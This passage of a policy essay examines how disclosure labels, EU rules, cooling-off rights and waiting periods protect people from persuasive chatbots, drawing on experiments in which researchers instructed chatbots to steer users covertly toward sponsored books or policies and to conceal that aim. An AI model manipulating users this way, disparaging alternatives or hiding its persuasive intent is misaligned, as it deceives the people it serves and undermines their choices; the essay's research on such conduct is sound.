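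On this theory, a notice protects a person by triggering that recognition. For this to work, she has to see the notice, learn something new from it, connect it with what the chatbot is telling her, and adjust her judgment by about the right amount. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr cite earlier research on the need for new information, which found that disclosing a motive changes people's responses when they had not noticed the motive but does little when it was obvious.

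An identity label would help the man with the pension if he had mistaken the chatbot for a human employee. Otherwise he would learn nothing new from it, like a patient who is told that AI was used when she can already see the chat window. The label also gives no hint of a motive, and it could even reassure someone who thinks computers are impartial.

A sponsorship label reveals a motive, but the man would still have to work out how that motive had shaped the conversation. With an intent disclosure, he would have less to work out. If he knew that the chatbot had been instructed to sell him the provider's annuity by stressing security, he could ask what it had left out.

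### Labels on sponsored books

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a large catalogue. Their software randomly marked a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the rest, and someone choosing blindly would have picked one 20 per cent of the time.

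Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. Others used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but did nothing else to promote them. In the remaining three groups, the researchers told the chatbot to steer people towards the sponsored books. One of these groups got no warning or label. Another got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, along with a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In the last group, the researchers also told the chatbot to persuade so subtly that nobody would notice.

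Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Kept the book before the explanation | Kept it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot, no persuasion | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
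| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as favoured. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the result doesn't rule out an effect. The groups with and without labels also came from two studies run about two weeks apart, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people between them.

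Only 39.9 per cent of the people who got the warning and labels said afterwards that the recommendations were biased. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people took the "Sponsored" label to describe the book and did not apply it to the chatbot's arguments.

The chatbots' tactics suggest a further reason. The models praised the sponsored books, and they added caveats to the others or described them in a flat sentence or two. Running down the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praise did, though this is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. A "Sponsored" label marks the promoted book but not the dull description of its competitor. The clinic's chatbot could likewise label sterilisation as the option that earns the clinic more and still dismiss the implant in one sentence.

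Some people may not notice a label. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) describe their study of 179 people who did everyday tasks with a chatbot. Half of those whose chatbot clearly labelled its sponsored suggestions reported no advertising language in its answers. Many participants preferred the answers with advertising and found them friendlier.

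In the book experiment, subtlety made the chatbot harder to detect but less persuasive. The labelled hard sell steered significantly more people than the hidden soft sell (55.5 per cent against 40.7 per cent). A company could therefore follow a labelling rule, keep its chatbot just as pushy, and lose few sales.

Before the researchers explained the experiment, the share of people who kept their book did not differ significantly between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people. It is weak evidence, because people probably didn't care much which book they had chosen. In every group, most preferred a dollar to a book, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40.

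After the explanation, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups. The fall was as large among people who had seen the labels, so they evidently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels. Most people still stood by their choice. In the group with no notice and no subtlety, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had first kept their book switched to the dollar. A later explanation may therefore change few minds, and the man with the annuity might not get one until it was too late to cancel.

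### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a disclosure of a chatbot's intent to persuade on 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Each person talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, with instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

A control group saw no notice. A second group saw a card before the chat telling them that they were about to talk to an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout. A third group saw the same card with much more on it:

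- that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and which policy it would promote
- that it also had instructions to conceal this aim
- the wording of the instructions themselves
- that it would use facts, data and expert opinions to persuade them.

A banner during the chat reminded this group of the chatbot's purpose. Neither group could skip the card for at least ten seconds.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the control group, by 13.1 points with the identity label and by 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the intent disclosure reduced the chatbot's effect by 6.8 points compared with the identity label (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

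The evidence that the identity label made no meaningful difference is stronger than an ordinary null result. The researchers had decided in advance that a change of less than 3.7 points would be too small to matter, and their data ruled out anything larger. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8 per cent remembered it, but they learned nothing from it. In the control group, 98 per cent already knew they were talking to a chatbot, and 29.5 per cent reported remembering an AI label that had never appeared.

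People who saw the intent disclosure responded much as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. They were more aware that the chatbot was trying to influence them, looked harder for flaws in its arguments, and rated it as colder and more manipulative. In their messages, 15.5 per cent openly disagreed with it, about twice the share in the other groups. They weren't significantly angrier and didn't cut the conversation short. If anything, they wrote slightly more messages.

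About half of the chatbot's effect remained even with a notice far more explicit than any company is likely to volunteer. Some of the remaining 6.3 points may not be persuasion, because people's answers can shift when they think about a policy and answer the same questions twice, and the experiment had no group that skipped the chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the disclosure might work less well after people have seen it many times. A customer who passes the same card every week could stop reading it, just as most people stopped reading terms of service.

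### Why the two experiments disagree

Chance could account for part of the difference between the two experiments' results, because their plausible ranges overlap. In the book experiment, instructing the chatbot to persuade raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points. The warning and labels removed 5.7 of those points, or about a sixth, but the confidence interval extends to 15.2 points, or 44 per cent. In the policy experiment, the intent disclosure removed about half of the shift, with a plausible range from a third to 70 per cent.

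The wording probably explains more of the difference. Book buyers learned that the chatbot would promote some products, and they could see which ones. People in the policy experiment also learned how the chatbot would argue and that it had been instructed to hide its aim. That last fact may account for much of the effect, since people resent concealment more than salesmanship. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the whole card at once, so they can't tell which part mattered.

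In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg's fund experiment, the bank's chatbot swayed investors about as much as the neutral one did, perhaps because they didn't know which fund the bank gained from and couldn't tell in which direction to correct the advice. Book buyers could see exactly which products the chatbot was promoting, but that barely helped them. Labels may therefore need to show which way the advice is biased, though that may not be enough.

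The topics also differ in how much people already know about them. Someone who hears an argument for a new tax usually has opinions and experience to set against it. A person choosing between five unfamiliar novels has little to go on except descriptions written by the persuader. The pension decision is closer to the novels, because the man has never bought an annuity and gets most of his information about annuities from the chatbot. Even if he distrusted the chatbot, he would need another source to correct what it told him.

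Finally, the researchers measured different outcomes. In the policy experiment, an opinion could move by 3 points on a 100-point scale, whereas people in the book experiment either chose a sponsored book or didn't. A buyer who discounts half of the chatbot's praise may still prefer the sponsored book to the other four. People in the policy experiment may also have reported smaller changes to avoid seeming gullible, since they had just read that a machine was trying to change their minds. People choosing a book to keep would have felt less of that pressure.

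Existing evidence can't separate these explanations, because nobody has tested all three messages on the same decision. A useful experiment would give people a real choice between two savings products and randomly show them no notice, an identity label, a sponsorship label or an intent disclosure. It would also need to vary whether the chatbot recommended the better or worse product.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse

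Research on human advisers shows how disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look gave them an estimate. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Some of the guessers paired with the second kind of adviser knew about this conflict of interest.

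Advisers exaggerated more when the guesser knew about the conflict. Guessers discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so they guessed less accurately than people who had not been told about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may inflate their estimates to make up for an expected discount, and that disclosure may ease their consciences because the guesser has had fair warning.

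*The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), a later study by Sunita Sah with Loewenstein and Cain, found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because they now knew that refusing would cost the adviser money. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or change their minds later. A chatbot user may feel less of this pressure, since the software earns nothing for itself. The woman at the clinic might feel it on the day of the operation, when she meets the surgeon and knows what the clinic stands to earn.

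Neither chatbot experiment shows extra exaggeration after a disclosure. It could not have happened in the policy experiment, because the model had no information about which notice a person had seen. In the book experiment, the models' instructions mentioned the labels, but the models used nearly the same tactics as in the group without labels. The main difference was that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

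A company can reach the same result through testing, even though software has no conscience to ease. Suppose a new warning makes customers give less weight to the pension chatbot's advice, and sales fall. If the provider then tests many versions of the chatbot and keeps the one that sells most, it will tend to keep one that overcomes the warning, even if nobody at the company intends this. A regulator that tests a warning once, before companies have adapted to it, could therefore overestimate how well it will protect people.

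### When a label puts people off

Labelling text as AI-written can change readers' behaviour if they do not already know that an AI wrote it. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a field trial with 152,634 users of an Asian car-buying website, where the average car cost about $62,000. Most users saw a short summary of other customers' reviews on each car's page. The researchers varied whether the summary covered both strengths and weaknesses or only strengths, and whether its label credited an AI, a human editor or nobody.

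With balanced summaries, the AI label had opposite effects at different stages:

| Balanced summary | Views leading to a dealer appointment | Purchases | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 2.51% | 70 | 21,722 |
| "Human Editor-Generated" | 2.41% | 97 | 21,807 |
| "AI-Generated" | 2.97% | 38 | 22,571 |

When the summary carried an AI label, more people asked to speak to a dealer, but only about half as many bought a car. Choi and colleagues suggest that people trusted the labeled summary more because they assumed an AI had read all the reviews. In their account, the strengths it listed made the car seem worth a closer look, but the weaknesses mattered more when people decided whether to buy. Distrust of AI alone would not explain why more people asked to speak to a dealer.

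The purchase figures are based on few sales, and the pattern did not hold across the trial. When summaries listed only strengths, 87 people who saw the AI label bought a car, compared with 85 who saw no label. In the conference response *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, Holtz (2026) pointed out that the main finding depends on a couple of the trial's seven groups, and that making so many comparisons makes chance results more likely.

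If the finding is right, it is hard to say whether the label protected anyone. The summaries were not meant to sell a particular car. Some buyers may have avoided buying a car they couldn't afford to run, while others may have given up one that would have suited them. The trial recorded purchases but not whether people were happy with them.

Warnings about persuasion raise the same difficulty, because people may discount good advice along with bad. The fund experiment allows a rough estimate of the trade-off. Suppose a warning halved both of the neutral chatbot's effects, the 23.6-point gain from good advice and the 29.3-point loss from bad. About 14.7 fewer of every 100 investors given bad advice would then choose the worse fund, and about 11.8 fewer of every 100 given good advice would choose the better one. If every mistake counts equally, the warning does more good than harm only when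 the chatbot promotes the worse fund more than about 45 per cent of the time (11.8 ÷ 26.5).

Putting a warning on every chatbot would therefore be a mistake. Warnings make more sense where the operator profits from one answer, and they should give people something specific to check. A notice that the pension chatbot "may be biased" gives the man reason to doubt everything it says, including its accurate explanation of how annuities work. It would be more useful to tell him that the chatbot does not compare other insurers' rates and that some insurers pay more to people with heart conditions. That would correct the omission without casting doubt on the useful advice.

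### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), these rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* explains that, under the main rule, a company that provides a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context.

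The article also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Companies that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it. Companies must also disclose when content is a deepfake, or when text that informs the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* explains that lawmakers postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, but left Article 50 largely unchanged. The exception is the duty to mark synthetic content, for which systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator, confirms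 that systems that interact directly with people did not get this extra time. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

Article 50 therefore requires only one of the three messages, the identity label, which made no meaningful difference in the policy experiment. It does not require even that label when the use of AI is obvious, as it was to nearly everyone in the control group. If the man lived in the EU, his provider could comply by putting "AI assistant" at the top of the chat. The rule is more useful where people could be fooled, such as on a phone call with a synthetic voice. It prevents a company from passing its software off as a human adviser, but it was not designed to tell customers what the software is for.

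The duty to tell people about emotion recognition comes a little closer to requiring disclosure of a method of persuasion. But the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. The clinic would have to tell the woman if its chatbot inferred fear from her face or voice, but not if it inferred it from what she typed.

Sponsorship labels come from other laws. EU consumer law already restricts hidden advertising, and Tang and Shin note that American rules require advertisements to carry a disclosure. These rules fit a shopping chatbot paid to promote a book, but they fit the pension provider less well because it is recommending its own product and nobody has paid for the placement.

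Article 50 does not require an intent disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a possible model in the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain the main reasons someone is seeing them. The regulation does not cover chatbots. A similar rule for chatbots would require the operator to state what choice the system was built to encourage and how it encourages that choice.

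Such a rule would depend on the operator's honesty, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want intent disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Quoting the chatbot's instructions, as their experiment did, may not be enough. The pension provider could truthfully publish instructions to "help customers choose a retirement product" after training the model with rewards for selling annuities. An auditor would have to examine both the prompt and how the provider trained and selected the model.

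## Waiting periods and rights to cancel

A notice has to work while the person is still talking to the chatbot. Lawmakers also have an older way to protect people from pressure, which is to give them time. A waiting period delays when a decision takes effect. A cooling-off right lets someone cancel within a fixed time after agreeing, without giving a reason.

### Before the act or after it

A right to cancel is useful only if the decision can be undone. It can protect the man with the pension, because his insurer can return his money, but a patient considering sterilisation needs time to reconsider before the operation.

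Waiting periods and rights to cancel also differ in what happens when people do nothing. If a buyer has a right to cancel but puts off thinking about it, the sale stands. If a patient has to come back after a month to confirm that she wants an operation, she won't have it unless she returns. She loses this protection if the clinic books the operation on the day she signs, because she would then have to cancel it, much as the buyer has to cancel the sale.

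American law on loans secured on a home combines a waiting period with a right to cancel. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) describes how the House of Representatives voted in 1968 to make lenders disclose the terms three days before such a loan, but the final law instead gave borrowers the right to cancel within three business days afterwards. Under the current regulation, *Right of rescission* (eCFR), the lender may not release any money during those three days except into escrow, where a third party holds it, so a borrower who cancels has nothing to pay back.

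Under the regulation, borrowers can waive the right only to meet a genuine personal financial emergency, which they must describe in a signed statement. Lenders may not supply a printed waiver form. If the lender never delivers the required notice or the loan's main figures, the right can last for three years.

### Consumer rights to cancel

Lawmakers originally designed rights to cancel for door-to-door selling. A customer could walk out of a shop, but at home she had to ask the salesman to leave, which many people find rude. She also couldn't compare prices while he was there. The FTC, the American consumer regulator, adopted its Cooling-Off Rule in 1972 to deal with these problems, and similar rights now cover other kinds of sale.

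| Rule | Time to cancel | What it covers | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Cooling-Off Rule | 3 business days | Sales at a home, workplace or temporary venue | Sales made entirely online, by post or by phone; insurance, securities and real estate |
| US loans secured on a home | 3 business days | Most loans secured on the borrower's main home | Mortgages to buy the home |
| EU financial contracts made at a distance | 14 days, or 30 for personal pensions | Financial services sold online or by phone | Securities, fund units and other products whose price moves with the market |
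| EU individual life insurance | 14 to 30 days, set by each country | Individual life policies | Countries may exempt policies of six months or less |

According to the FTC, its rule also excludes home sales under $25 and sales at temporary venues under $130. It would not cover an American who bought an annuity from a chatbot, both because the sale took place online and because the product was insurance. State insurance law might still give the buyer some time to return the policy.

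The EU's right to cancel excludes products whose prices fluctuate, because buyers could otherwise speculate without risk. Someone could buy fund units, wait 13 days, then keep them if they had risen or return them if they had fallen. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means that a chatbot could steer a saver into an unsuitable fund and he would have no right to a refund. He could usually sell the units, though perhaps at a loss.

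An annuity falls under the life insurance rule, which the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, reproduces in *Cancellation period*. The period runs from the day the customer learns that the contract exists. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *ICOBS 7.1 The right to cancel* gives consumers 30 days to cancel policies that pay out on death or illness and 14 days for most other insurance. Separate FCA rules give people who buy a pension annuity 30 days. The man can therefore undo his one tap for 30 days, but not after that.

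### New EU rules for contracts made online

The EU rewrote its rules on distance selling of financial services in Directive (EU) 2023/2673. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023), the new rules have applied since 19 June 2026. Two of them directly affect chatbots.

Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, a trader who makes contracts through a website or app must provide a withdrawal function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear. It must stay visible and available for the whole withdrawal period. The customer fills in a short statement, presses a second button to confirm, and receives an acknowledgement with the date and time. The duty covers every online contract that carries a right of withdrawal under the EU's consumer rights directive, including contracts for ordinary goods. A company can still offer a chatbot that tries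 to change customers' minds, but it can't require them to talk to the chatbot to cancel.

The second gives people a right to reach a human. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) mentions chatbots and robo-advice in its preamble, and states that a customer should always be able to speak to a person before agreeing, free of charge and during business hours. After the contract is made, the right applies only in justified cases. In Ireland, *You now have a new legal right to speak to a human* (Hosford and Burne, 2026) reported that consumers could use the right from 3 July. On the same day, Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* described it as coming soon.

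The right to speak to a human may not cover annuities. According to the preamble, the directive's rules on explanations do not apply where another EU law on a financial service has its own, such as the law on selling insurance. An insurer could therefore argue that its customers do not have this right under the directive. Where the right does apply, the human works for the trader. She may notice that a customer is confused, but she has an interest in making the sale and is no more independent than the chatbot.

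Under the directive, the trader must also send a reminder if a customer gets the required information less than a day before he is bound by the contract. Most purchases made by tapping a quote in a chat window meet this condition. The trader must write to the customer between one and seven days after the contract is made, telling him that he can withdraw and how. The reminder helps because people forget their cooling-off rights, though sector rules may displace this duty too.

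### How often buyers cancel

Few people use these rights. In 2010, Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of a right to cancel, 35 per cent said that no buyer had ever cancelled within three days, and another 29 per cent said that fewer than 1 per cent of buyers had.

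Older studies also suggest that buyers rarely cancel. In a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the FTC, none of those who had bought from a door-to-door seller, at a product party or at work had used the rule to cancel. In a companion survey of direct-selling companies, executives estimated that customers cancelled about 0.3 per cent of contracts within three days.

Buyers may rarely use their right to cancel because they are happy with their purchases. Most buyers in the consumer survey said they were very satisfied, and only 28 said they were less satisfied than that. In an interview for Marketplace's *cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern added that sellers may offer better deals when they know customers can cancel, so fewer customers want to. Low use could also mean that the rights do nothing. The evidence doesn't settle which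 explanation is right, because none of these studies measured how many people who kept their purchase would have been better off cancelling.

The right to cancel can also expire before buyers have a reason to use it. In the 1981 survey, 82 per cent received their goods only after the three days had run out, so they could not judge the goods while they could still cancel. The problem is worse with annuities, because the payments arrive every month as promised and a buyer may never find out that another insurer would have paid more.

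People may also fail to use a right to cancel for psychological reasons. In an experiment Sovern cites, researchers gave people either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then let them swap. About nine in ten kept what they had, whichever it was. People also tend to stick with a decision because admitting a mistake is unpleasant, and they overestimate how likely they are to get round to cancelling. A hesitant customer may therefore buy because of a promise that "you can always change your mind" and then never cancel. Of the businesses Sovern asked, 31 per cent thought the right to cancel made people more willing to buy, though 58 per cent did not.

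How people hear about the right to cancel seems to matter. Among sellers who only handed over the written notice, 53 per cent said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27 per cent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Sellers chose whether to mention it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Sovern also relied on the sellers' own accounts, and the nine in ten businesses that refused to take part may include the pushiest. Still, a chatbot could easily be made to mention the right aloud, and its operator would have a record of it.

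These rates imply that a cooling-off right would help few of the people whom a chatbot misleads. In the earlier example, a provider's chatbot steers about 290 out of 10,000 customers into a worse annuity. If 1 per cent of them cancelled, three would get their money back. Even if misled customers were ten times as likely to cancel, 261 would keep the worse product. The right is still worth having because it costs honest firms little. More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question on cost said it had cost them nothing or very little.

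### Medical waiting periods

The best-known medical waiting period, for sterilisation, was introduced in response to abuse. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, arranged the sterilisation of two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had marked a form with an X, believing it was for contraceptive injections. The lawsuit revealed that officials elsewhere had threatened women with the loss of their welfare benefits if they refused to be sterilised. The federal government introduced a 72-hour wait, which it extended to 30 days from 1979.

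The rule still governs sterilisation paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. The patient must be at least 21 and sign a federal form between 30 and 180 days before the operation. A form signed during labour is invalid. If she gives birth early or needs emergency abdominal surgery, the wait can shrink to 72 hours. The federal wait doesn't apply to women with private insurance.

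Australia uses a shorter delay to protect patients from commercial pressure. Since July 2023, the Medical Board of Australia has required adults who want cosmetic surgery to wait at least seven days after giving informed consent. The surgeon may not book the operation or take a deposit during that time, so a patient who changes their mind has no deposit to lose and nothing to cancel. Patients under 18 must wait three months. All patients need a referral from a doctor who works independently of the surgeon. They must also have at least two consultations, and the surgeon can't ask them to sign the consent form at the first.

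Laws on assisted dying have moved towards shorter waits for people close to death, for whom a delay takes up a larger share of the time they have left. Oregon requires 15 days between a patient's first and second spoken requests, but since 2020 has exempted people likely to die sooner. Canada abolished its ten-day reflection period in 2021 for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable. Its government said that the delay had prolonged suffering, and that some patients had refused pain relief for fear of losing the capacity to confirm their request. For people who are not near death, Canada requires the assessment to take at least 90 days.

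Many American states have imposed waits of 24 to 72 hours before an abortion. These waits are harder to classify as protection, because many of the legislators who voted for them wanted fewer abortions. Delay also doesn't keep both options open equally, because a woman who waits remains pregnant, and after some weeks she may need a different procedure or pass the legal limit.

### Whether delays improve decisions

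There is good evidence that a short delay can prevent one kind of irreversible act, gun homicide. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared American states over time as they adopted or dropped rules that make buyers wait a few days for a gun, and found that these rules reduced gun homicides by roughly 17 per cent. The waits presumably work because some buyers are furious when they try to buy a gun and calm down before they receive it. A delay would likewise protect someone who agreed to surgery in a panic, but it would do less for someone who agreed calmly after hearing one-sided facts.

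For sterilisation, nobody has shown that the 30-day wait reduces regret. The survey data that Chiang and colleagues analysed can't be used to test this, because they record a woman's insurance when she was interviewed and not when she had the operation. The wait also does not help a woman compare sterilisation with an alternative such as an implant if nobody tells her about it. In one study cited in the same paper, 28.6 per cent of sterilised women said they had not discussed alternatives with their clinician.

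Utah's 72-hour wait for abortion gives some idea of how many people change their minds during a waiting period. For *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, Roberts, Turok and colleagues (2016) recruited 500 women at their first clinic visit and reached 309 of them later. By then, 86 per cent of those 309 had had the abortion and 8 per cent no longer wanted one. Some of that 8 per cent may have benefited from the extra time, but the study had no comparison group, and some women would have changed their minds before an appointment anyway. The actual wait averaged eight days, because women had to arrange a second visit.

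Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2021), in *New evidence on the effects of mandatory waiting periods for abortion*, studied a Tennessee rule that took effect in 2015 and required a 48-hour wait and two trips. The share of abortions that took place in the second trimester rose by more than half compared with what they would have expected without the rule. The rule was meant to give women time to think, but it caused some of them to have later and more complicated procedures.

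### People who lose access because of a wait

The Medicaid rule causes the most trouble for women who want to be sterilised just after childbirth. Surgeons can operate easily then, the woman is already in hospital, and pregnancy may be the only time she has insurance. But she must have signed the consent form at least 30 days earlier. *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* notes that she can do this only if she has had prenatal care, and suggests that the rule is one reason poorer women and women from ethnic minorities are less likely to get the operation they asked for.

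Godcharles, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests*, examined a year of births at a large Philadelphia hospital. Of 223 women who asked to be sterilised after giving birth, 91 left without the operation. Based on the paper's figures, the share who left without it was 46 per cent among women on Medicaid and 32 per cent among those with commercial insurance. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the most common reason women did not get the operation was the lack of a valid Medicaid form.

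The waiting period can't explain all the unfulfilled requests for sterilisation in Philadelphia. In the study, about 90 per cent of the women who had a caesarean were sterilised as they had asked, compared with 30 per cent of those who gave birth vaginally. A surgeon performing a caesarean can sterilise the woman during the same operation, but the other women needed a free operating theatre, which abolishing the form would not have provided.

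When they left hospital, 48 per cent of the women who had asked for sterilisation but not received it were using some contraception, compared with 74 per cent of women who had never asked. Within the following year, nineteen of the women who had missed the operation had it and five became pregnant again. Their pregnancy rate was about the same as the other women's, but the numbers are too small to rule out a difference. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* reports on a study of high-risk patients in which 17 per cent were pregnant again within 27 months.

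Chiang and colleagues argue that the wait makes the timing of sterilisation "a constrained choice" for low-income patients. The criticism is fair, but many people hesitate to repeal the rule because of its history. Officials singled out poor women because they were poor, and without the rule, a doctor under pressure to meet a target could still ask a patient to sign an hour after giving birth. A better rule would apply to all patients, whatever their insurance, and would let a clinician shorten the wait if the patient would otherwise lose her chance to have the operation and someone outside the team confirmed that she wanted it.

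### Whether AI influence fades

Cooling-off rights are based on the assumption that a sales pitch becomes less persuasive once the salesman has gone. The early supporters of these laws were thinking of embarrassment and fatigue, which pass quickly. But chatbots persuade largely with facts and arguments, and the two best studies of how long the effect lasts suggest that it fades little in a few days.

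In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it with evidence tailored to their reasons, over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not shrunk two months later.

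Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, found that the persuasive effect faded more. Their experiments involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain and covered 707 political issues. When they contacted some participants again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

A rough calculation shows what this would mean for legal deadlines. Suppose that 40 per cent of an effect remains after 30 days and that it fades at a constant rate. The share left after *t* days is then 0.4^(t/30):

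| Length of pause | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 91% |
| 7 days | 81% |
| 14 days | 65% |
| 30 days | 40% |

The early figures could be too high, because memories often fade quickly at first and slowly later, and the study took measurements only at the start and end of the month. With the results from Costello's team, every row would be 100 per cent. Either way, the three days in the American rules look far too short for the effect of a persuasive argument to wear off.

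Both studies concern beliefs, and their findings may not hold for purchases. Someone who has bought an annuity has a reason to keep believing it was a good idea, which would make the influence last longer. Any doubts would also help him only if he acted on them. In the book experiment described earlier, most people who had kept a book still kept it after the researchers explained how the chatbot had steered them. On the other hand, having money at stake gives people a reason to check, and no one in the belief studies stood to lose £150,000 by being wrong.

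Influence sometimes should last, as when people give up a conspiracy theory for good reasons. A delay weakens the effect of good advice as well as bad, and a person who has forgotten half of what a chatbot explained about annuities may be a worse judge of them by day 14. Waiting helps only if the person learns something in the meantime, as the earlier discussion of option value showed.

### A pause with the chatbot still there

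The salesman of the 1970s had to leave eventually, but the man's chatbot is still on his phone during the cancellation period, and it's the obvious place for him to raise doubts. If he asks on day five whether he made a mistake, a system rewarded for completed sales will probably reassure him, perhaps with a true fact he hadn't heard before. The two belief studies measured the effect that remained after the conversation had ended. If the conversation continues, the effect may not fade at all.

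The buyer may need to know when payments start or how to cancel, and the provider's chatbot can tell him, so banning all contact between them would be too crude. A workable rule would let the chatbot answer such questions but forbid it to start conversations about the purchase, argue against cancelling or offer incentives to stay. If he asked whether he had chosen well, it would have to refer him to someone else. Regulators could check compliance from the transcripts. The EU's withdrawal button already helps by letting him cancel without using the chatbot.

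A general assistant may have no stake in the annuity, but if it helped him decide, its record of the conversation will contain the same reasons and gaps, so it may well repeat itself when he asks it to think again. He would do better to open a new conversation without saying what he has already decided.

Independent advice can reveal a fact that somebody had a reason to leave out, which a pause alone can't do. When a chatbot is involved, the equivalent of the independent adviser in undue influence cases would be someone who earns nothing from the sale and hears from the customer directly instead of relying on the chatbot's summary. In Britain, people aged 50 or over with a pension pot of this kind can get a free appointment with Pension Wise, a government-backed guidance service. It can explain the alternatives to an annuity and tell the man to mention his health when he asks for quotes,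 but it won't recommend a product.

People also need advice while they can still act on it. If the man had a Pension Wise session on day 35, he would only learn what he had lost. A week that included a conversation with an independent adviser would protect him better than a month without one.

### The operation and the annuity

The woman at the clinic needs a waiting period before surgery, and a month's delay would do her little harm beyond the inconvenience. She isn't about to give birth or lose her insurance, and an implant could prevent pregnancy while she thinks. If she has wanted the operation for years, she might reasonably resent the delay, so the clinic could count the time since any earlier request to her own doctor towards the waiting period.

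What happens during that month matters more than its length. The surgeon should meet her early in the month, not on the day of the operation. A doctor with no connection to the clinic should discuss the implant and the coil with her. The Australian ban on deposits would suit her case well, because she could then decide against the operation by not booking it. The clinic's chatbot should not send her messages about sterilisation in the meantime.

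The man can rely on a right to cancel, but he would be safer if silence didn't count as agreement. In 1970 the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, proposed a model law under which a consumer who bought something away from the seller's premises owed nothing until he confirmed the purchase in writing. Under a similar rule for annuities, the provider would hold the man's quote for a week or two, and the sale would lapse unless he confirmed it. Somebody would have to bear the cost if interest rates moved in the meantime, so the insurer would probably charge a little to guarantee the quote. The charge would be worth paying, because the purchase will set his income for the rest of his life.

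If the law leaves the sale and the 30-day period unchanged, a reminder could still help. It should reach him around the tenth day, outside the chat. The most useful addition to a statement of his rights would be the income another insurer would pay a 66-year-old with his heart condition, printed beside the cancellation link.

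## Consent when an AI agent acts on a person's behalf

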